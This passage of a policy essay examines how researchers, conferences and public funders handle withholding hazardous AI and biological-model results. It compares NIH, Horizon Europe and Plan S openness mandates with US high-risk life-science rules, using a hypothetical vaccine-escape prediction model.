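Physicists attempted a much stricter form of restraint in 1939. Leo Szilard, who feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, got colleagues to agree to send new papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*. The journal would record when it received each paper but delay publication, so physicists could still prove that they had been first. The plan failed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*, which supports the common objection that one group outside an agreement can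 defeat it. But the plan included a way to protect researchers' credit for their discoveries, a problem that machine learning conferences have not addressed. Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that Salesforce consulted about CTRL, notes that researchers who hold back a discovery may lose the credit for it because they have no way to register it without publishing.

The 2026 NeurIPS rules cover what authors release as well as what they write, and they leave some room to withhold code or vet a dataset's users. Without such exceptions, an openness rule can penalize researchers for being cautious. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that withholds its training data to prevent harm and has its paper rejected under a conference's public-data rule. But like the earlier rules, the 2026 rules often apply too late to affect a preprint.

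### Individual refusals

Joseph Redmon went further than any conference had asked and stopped doing computer vision research. As a doctoral student at the University of Washington, he had helped create YOLO, a fast program for finding objects in images, and had released it for anyone to use. He announced his decision in February 2020, during a Twitter discussion about the new impact statements, saying that he had enjoyed the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and its threat to privacy.

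Other developers published a new version of YOLO about two months later. Redmon's departure evidently did not stop the technology, and he couldn't take back the code he had already released. This outcome counts against leaving the field as a way to prevent harm, but it doesn't show that he was wrong to leave. Someone who thinks it wrong to help build surveillance tools has a reason to stop even if others will continue.

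Colleagues also put pressure on one another. One researcher told Shevlane that anyone in their circle at Berkeley who worked on autonomous weapons would probably be shunned. The same researcher said that many people worked on computer vision that was very close to surveillance and defence, and "no one thinks twice about that." If this is typical, researchers judge a project more by its stated purpose than by what others could do with it. A voice cloner that scammers could easily use would attract little disapproval if it were presented as a tool for patients who have lost their speech.

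Other cautious researchers have published a paper but withheld part of the work. Face2Face and Grover, for example, described the work without giving readers everything they would need to repeat it. Most of Zhang's respondents would accept this kind of partial release.

Nobody knows how often academics withhold a result completely, because an unpublished project leaves no paper to count. The known cases therefore probably understate how much restraint there is. They may also mislead about who practises it, since people who explain their decision publicly tend to want others to do the same.

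Restraint can harm a researcher's career, a problem the surveys did not cover. Partnership on AI points out that a talented young researcher may prefer an employer with no review process, because publishing everything is better for a career. A professor with a permanent job can delay a paper for six months, but a doctoral student who needs publications to find work may not be able to. Partnership on AI also recognises that an organisation may hold back safe and useful research simply because refusing to publish feels safer. A review process would need to protect cautious researchers without making it standard to withhold work whenever there is doubt.

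### Open letters

Academics have sometimes demanded restraint from one another. In June 2020, researchers publicly pressed the publisher Springer to withdraw a paper that claimed to predict criminality from faces. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites the case as evidence that reviewers who consider only scientific merit can miss harmful work. However, critics also attacked the paper's methods, so the case is a poor test of whether academics would ask a publisher to drop a dangerous paper whose science was good.

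The letters that attracted the most attention were about companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as they had signed the 2001 letter in favour of free journals. Signing both was consistent, because the pause concerned what laboratories should build, not who could read papers. The 2023 letter said it was not asking for a pause in AI development generally, so a university group could support it and continue to publish as before.

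Some academics who were equally critical of the companies rejected the letter. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Mitchell and another colleague, who had together written a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, said it emphasised imagined future dangers over harm that companies were already causing. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose how they build their systems. Because this position combines more regulation with more openness, the dispute has more than two sides.

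That October Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and entrepreneur, signed a statement that Mozilla published in favour of open AI. The signatories admitted that people can misuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This argument is strong when outsiders can find a fault that the developer can then repair. It is weaker for a voice cloner, which is dangerous because it works as its developers intended.

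The disagreement became practical in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led the creation of ImageNet, opposed it. Li argued that developers would stop sharing their models if they could be held liable for how others used them, and that this would hurt universities, which depend on those models.

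Hardly any university could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered, so academics had little to fear from the safety rules. Li worried about which models they would still be able to download. Legislators had already narrowed one of the provisions that concerned her, requiring developers to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled. But developers would still have had to consider their possible liability when deciding whether to release weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones. Academics build many of the smaller, specialised models in biology.

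## What happens when a funder requires openness and a result looks hazardous?

Many academics who build biological models work with public money, and their funders now expect them to make papers free to read and to share data. A researcher who thinks her model could help someone start an epidemic runs little risk of losing her grant if she withholds only the model. The main mandates cover papers and data, barely cover code, and do not require anyone to release weights. One American rule that directly addresses weights forbids some researchers to share them.

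### Papers

*Ensuring Free, Immediate, and Equitable Access to Federally Funded Research* (Nelson, 2022), a memorandum from the White House science office, set the present American policy. Since 2013, agencies had been able to let publishers keep federally funded articles behind a paywall for up to 12 months. Nelson asked agencies to end that delay by 31 December 2025. She thought taxpayers should not have to wait for research they had paid for, and cited the COVID-19 pandemic, when immediate sharing had sped up discovery.

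The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, moved faster. Its new director brought the date forward to 1 July 2025 and called "maximum transparency" the agency's default position in NIH's *Accelerating Access to Research Results*. When a journal accepts a manuscript, the authors must now send it to PubMed Central, a free archive that makes it public on the day of publication. If they don't, NIH may delay the next instalment of the grant or take the failure into account in later funding decisions, according to UW–Madison Libraries' *NIH Public Access Policy Changes Coming July 1, 2025* (2025).

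The policy covers only manuscripts that a journal has accepted, according to the University of Iowa's *Notice of Updated Effective Date for the 2024 NIH Public Access Policy*, so it doesn't require anyone to post a preprint, submit a paper or describe every step of a method. A group can leave out a dangerous detail before submitting, but it can no longer use an embargo to delay free access after publication. This changes little for most machine learning papers, because the field's own campaigns had already made its main outlets free to read.

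European funders adopted this requirement earlier. Since 2021, Plan S, an agreement among research funders, has required immediate free access to the articles they fund, and the OECD's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) Policy Memorandum* describes the American policy as closely aligned with it. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, sets the same condition for its grants. UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which its member states adopted in November 2021, also covers data, software and source code, but it is advice to governments and does not bind researchers.

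### Data

Nelson also wanted researchers to release the data behind an article when the article appears. She defined scientific data as recorded factual material good enough to validate and replicate a finding, a definition that excludes laboratory notebooks and physical specimens. Agencies can allow limits on release for legal, privacy, ethical, technical, intellectual property or security reasons, including national security. For data that would be unsafe to release in full, she suggested alternatives such as secure data centres and agreements that restrict what users may do.

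NIH's data policy took effect in January 2023. When NIH consulted the public on a draft, many people asked it to require sharing unless researchers could justify an exception. NIH (2020) declined to impose a "uniform requirement to share all scientific data", but told applicants to plan for as much sharing as was appropriate. It accepts ethical, legal and technical limits on sharing, which can also apply to data that do not come from human participants. A group may therefore have an ethical reason to withhold hazardous measurements of a virus, even though nobody's privacy is at stake. NIH programme staff, rather than the outside scientists who review the grant, judge the plans.

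In 2026 NIH reduced the plan to a short form. NIH (2026) reported that its institutes had evaluated over 1,100 plans and found most acceptable, either immediately or after minor changes, but many too long. Applicants now answer yes or no to whether they will share as much data as appropriate, share it by publication, and keep it available for long enough. Anyone who answers no must give a specific reason in at most 300 words. Applicants also state whether they will protect the people they study, but not whether someone could use the data to hurt others.

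Since 1 October 2026, NIH has also let researchers change an approved data plan without its permission, as long as they report the change in their progress report, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026). A group that discovers a danger partway through a project can therefore restrict its data first and explain afterwards. That same month, NIH stopped requiring data plans for its career development awards, according to the list of policy changes in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

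Under Horizon Europe, data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grant holders must put their data in a trusted repository and make them open to everyone, unless this would harm their legitimate interests or conflict with other obligations, such as security rules. They make the initial decision about what to close and give the reason in their data plan, which EU officials can question. Commercial exploitation counts as a legitimate interest, so the funder could hardly refuse a group that wanted to withhold data because it feared an epidemic.

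### Code and weights

NIH's new form has no question about code. SPARC (2026), a coalition that promotes open research, compared the data policies of four American health agencies and included related tools, software and code among the elements of a plan. But describing code in a plan is different from publishing it. Horizon Europe requires authors to tell readers which tools are needed to check a paper's conclusions. Those could include a trained model, but authors don't have to supply it unless their grant requires it.

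Neither Nelson's definition of scientific data nor NIH's mentions models, and "recorded factual material" is a strange description of weights, which are numbers that a computer adjusted until its predictions improved. Someone could still argue that weights are scientific data because other researchers may need them to replicate a finding, and the argument has some force for a paper whose main result is the model. If NIH did adopt this reading, a group could ask for an exception, as it can for other data.

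NIH's only rules that deal directly with model weights restrict them. NIH keeps some human genomes in controlled-access databases, which only approved researchers may use. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats the parameters of a generative model trained on these genomes as a derivative of the data. Approved users may share the model only with other approved users, and may not keep it after the project closes. NIH fears that such models could memorise and leak people's genomes, and calls the restriction a temporary pause.

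In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed broader controls on data about human participants. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, the draft covers genomic and protein data, among other types. Researchers could share these data openly only if participants had consented and the institution judged the risk very low, or if the law required it. NIH was still considering the draft in late November 2026.

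These restrictions show that a funder can limit the release of weights. NIH did so to protect the people whose DNA is in the training data, but it has no similar rule to protect people whom a misused model might harm.

| Mandate | Papers | Data | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Free on publication | Free on publication, with exceptions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
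| NIH | Free on publication, if in a journal | As much sharing as appropriate | No question in the data form | No duty to share, and a ban for some models |
| Horizon Europe | Free on publication | Open unless the plan justifies closure | Authors identify what readers need | Authors identify what readers need |
| Plan S | Free on publication | Encouraged | Encouraged | Not mentioned |
| UNESCO (advice only) | Open | Open, with exceptions | Open, with exceptions | Not mentioned |

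### Rules against dangerous biology

American grant holders in the life sciences also have to follow rules meant to prevent dangerous research. In 2024 the government combined its policies on dual-use biology and on experiments that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. Universities had prepared to apply the new policy from 6 May 2025, but the day before, the White House issued an executive order giving its science office 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

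The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026, nearly eleven months late. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that could seriously damage society and that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping a virus spread or evade a vaccine. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas this one concerns the possible consequences of the research.

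Applicants for federal life sciences money must now attest in writing whether their project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the university weighs the risks and benefits with the lead researcher. A single federal board then advises the agency, within 90 days where practicable. The government includes an "information hazard" among the harms reviewers should consider, so they can consider what a publication might teach people.

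These rules do not cover most machine learning. The government does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use a model to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government had chosen to monitor AI in this field rather than ban it.

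There is a reasonable case for that choice, because a model can't escape from a laboratory and most biological models pose no substantial risk. But it leaves a gap, since a team could post a dangerous design as a preprint before anyone proposed to build it. NIH (2026) has also drafted broader biosafety rules, but they cover research in laboratory settings and so would not fill it.

The July policy doesn't ban publication either. If a journal asks, authors must describe the precautions they took. The government suggests that journals consider stricter review for such papers, and a project's safety plan can include warning a publisher before submission. An author who posts a preprint first may have nobody to warn, unless the funder has made the grant conditional on limits to sharing.

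Breaking the July policy carries much harsher penalties than failing to deposit a paper. Both the researcher and the university can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences funding for up to five years. A scientist who must risk either breaking an open-access rule or misjudging a dangerous experiment therefore has a strong incentive to be cautious, at least in the laboratory.

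### Graded access to biological data

Other proposals would restrict the data used to train biological models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes "Biosecurity Data Levels", a scheme that would sort pathogen data by how much they would add to a model's dangerous abilities. Higher levels would have stricter controls, and most biological data would stay open. The levels are still hypotheses, because nobody yet knows exactly which data give a model which ability.

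Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at the nonprofit NTI, says it is an open question whether such controls could cover only data linked to human pathogens or would need to go further. She would focus them on the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years to train stronger models, and leave alone the sequences that anyone can already download, which add little risk.

Others would control access to the models. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes that developers rank tools by risk, set criteria for legitimate users and verify users' identities. Developers could also oversee how people use a tool. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes a single tiered framework to replace American agencies' incompatible agreements for using their biological data.

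The obvious drawback of access controls is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an admirer of both the data levels and NTI's framework, raises that question about the early days of the outbreak. Nelson had used the same pandemic to show the value of immediate openness. A workable system would need a way to release data quickly in an emergency and somebody with the authority to declare one.

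None of these proposals binds grant holders yet. If NIH adopted data levels, though, researchers who want to be careful could cite a recognised level on their data form instead of inventing their own argument for withholding a dataset.

### A publicly funded virus model

Suppose a university team applies for an NIH grant to predict which changes to a virus's surface protein would let the virus escape antibodies, in order to help design better vaccines. The team will train a model on public sequences and on new measurements it makes with harmless fragments of the protein. Halfway through the project, the team finds that the model is very good at picking changes that would defeat existing vaccines.

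Before applying, the lead researcher has to decide whether the July policy covers the project. The training is purely computational and the fragments cannot cause disease, so she can probably attest that the policy doesn't apply. The team also has to fill in the data form, but if it answers yes to the questions about sharing, it doesn't have to write anything about misuse. It could also leave some sensitive data out of the training, as Evo 2's developers did, because no mandate governs the choice of training data.

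| Output | What the team must do | What it may hold back | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Deposit the manuscript if a journal accepts it | Details, or the whole paper, before submission | The team and the journal |
| New measurements | Share them by publication, or by the end of the grant if unpublished | Whatever it can give a specific reason for | The team proposes, and NIH staff assess |
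| Code | Meet any condition the journal sets | All of it, if the journal agrees | The team and the journal |
| Weights | Nothing under NIH's general rules | All of them | The team |

The measurements are the hardest to withhold, because NIH's data policy covers them even if the team never publishes the paper. To withhold them, the team would have to report a change to its plan and explain it. Fear of an epidemic seems a strong ethical reason, and Nelson's memorandum also allows limits for security, but it is unclear from the form whether the risk of misuse counts. A cautious team would ask its NIH programme officer before the data were due. It might also offer the measurements to vetted vaccine researchers, which would preserve most of the data's scientific value.

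The weights are easier to handle, since the team can keep them private without asking NIH. It can also publish them without asking, even though they may be the most dangerous thing it has made. Its university may have its own rules about software, and a journal may insist that reviewers be able to test the model. A hosted version could satisfy the journal, but it would also let users look for harmful changes unless the team limited their queries.

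If the team had trained a generative model partly on controlled-access human genomes, perhaps to predict who is most vulnerable to infection, NIH would forbid the team to publish the weights. Colleagues without approval then could not check the model.

The situation would change again if the team wanted to test its predictions by building an altered virus, because reducing a vaccine's effectiveness is on the government's list of dangerous outcomes. Before starting the experiment, the team would have to tell NIH and go to the university's panel. No federal agency could fund the experiment if it met the full definition, and the federal board would have to review it first if there was a chance that it did.

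Agencies had 120 days to tell universities how to apply the July policy, but in late November NIH had still not issued its instructions and was keeping on hold the research it had already flagged. It is unclear how the policy applies to a researcher who finishes a design on a computer and wants only to publish it. A machine learning group is more likely to have a grant from the National Science Foundation than from NIH, and in November the foundation was still taking comments on a replacement for its own grant guide.

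### Openness as the default

The mandates allow the team to withhold a dangerous model, but they make sharing easier. Nobody at NIH will ask why the team released the weights, but to withhold a table of measurements, it has to give a specific reason that an official may question.

There is a good argument for making researchers justify withholding a result. They also withhold data because they fear rivals, because their files are disorganized, or because someone might find a mistake. If a funder didn't require an explanation, more researchers would probably withhold data, and the public would lose results it had paid for. Writing 300 words is little work for an exception that might prevent a disaster.

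The default can still mislead people. A researcher whose funder promises "maximum transparency" may assume she has to release everything, or tell worried colleagues she has no choice. She would be wrong about the weights, and usually about the data too. Horizon Europe reduces this risk by asking applicants whether someone could misuse their results. NIH could add the same question to its form.

Many applicants would tick "no" without much thought, just as many NeurIPS authors treated impact statements as a chore. But they would answer the question before starting the project, when they could still change what they build. NIH would also need people who could judge the answers. The federal board created by the July policy must draw on fields from microbiology to cybersecurity, but machine learning is not on the list.
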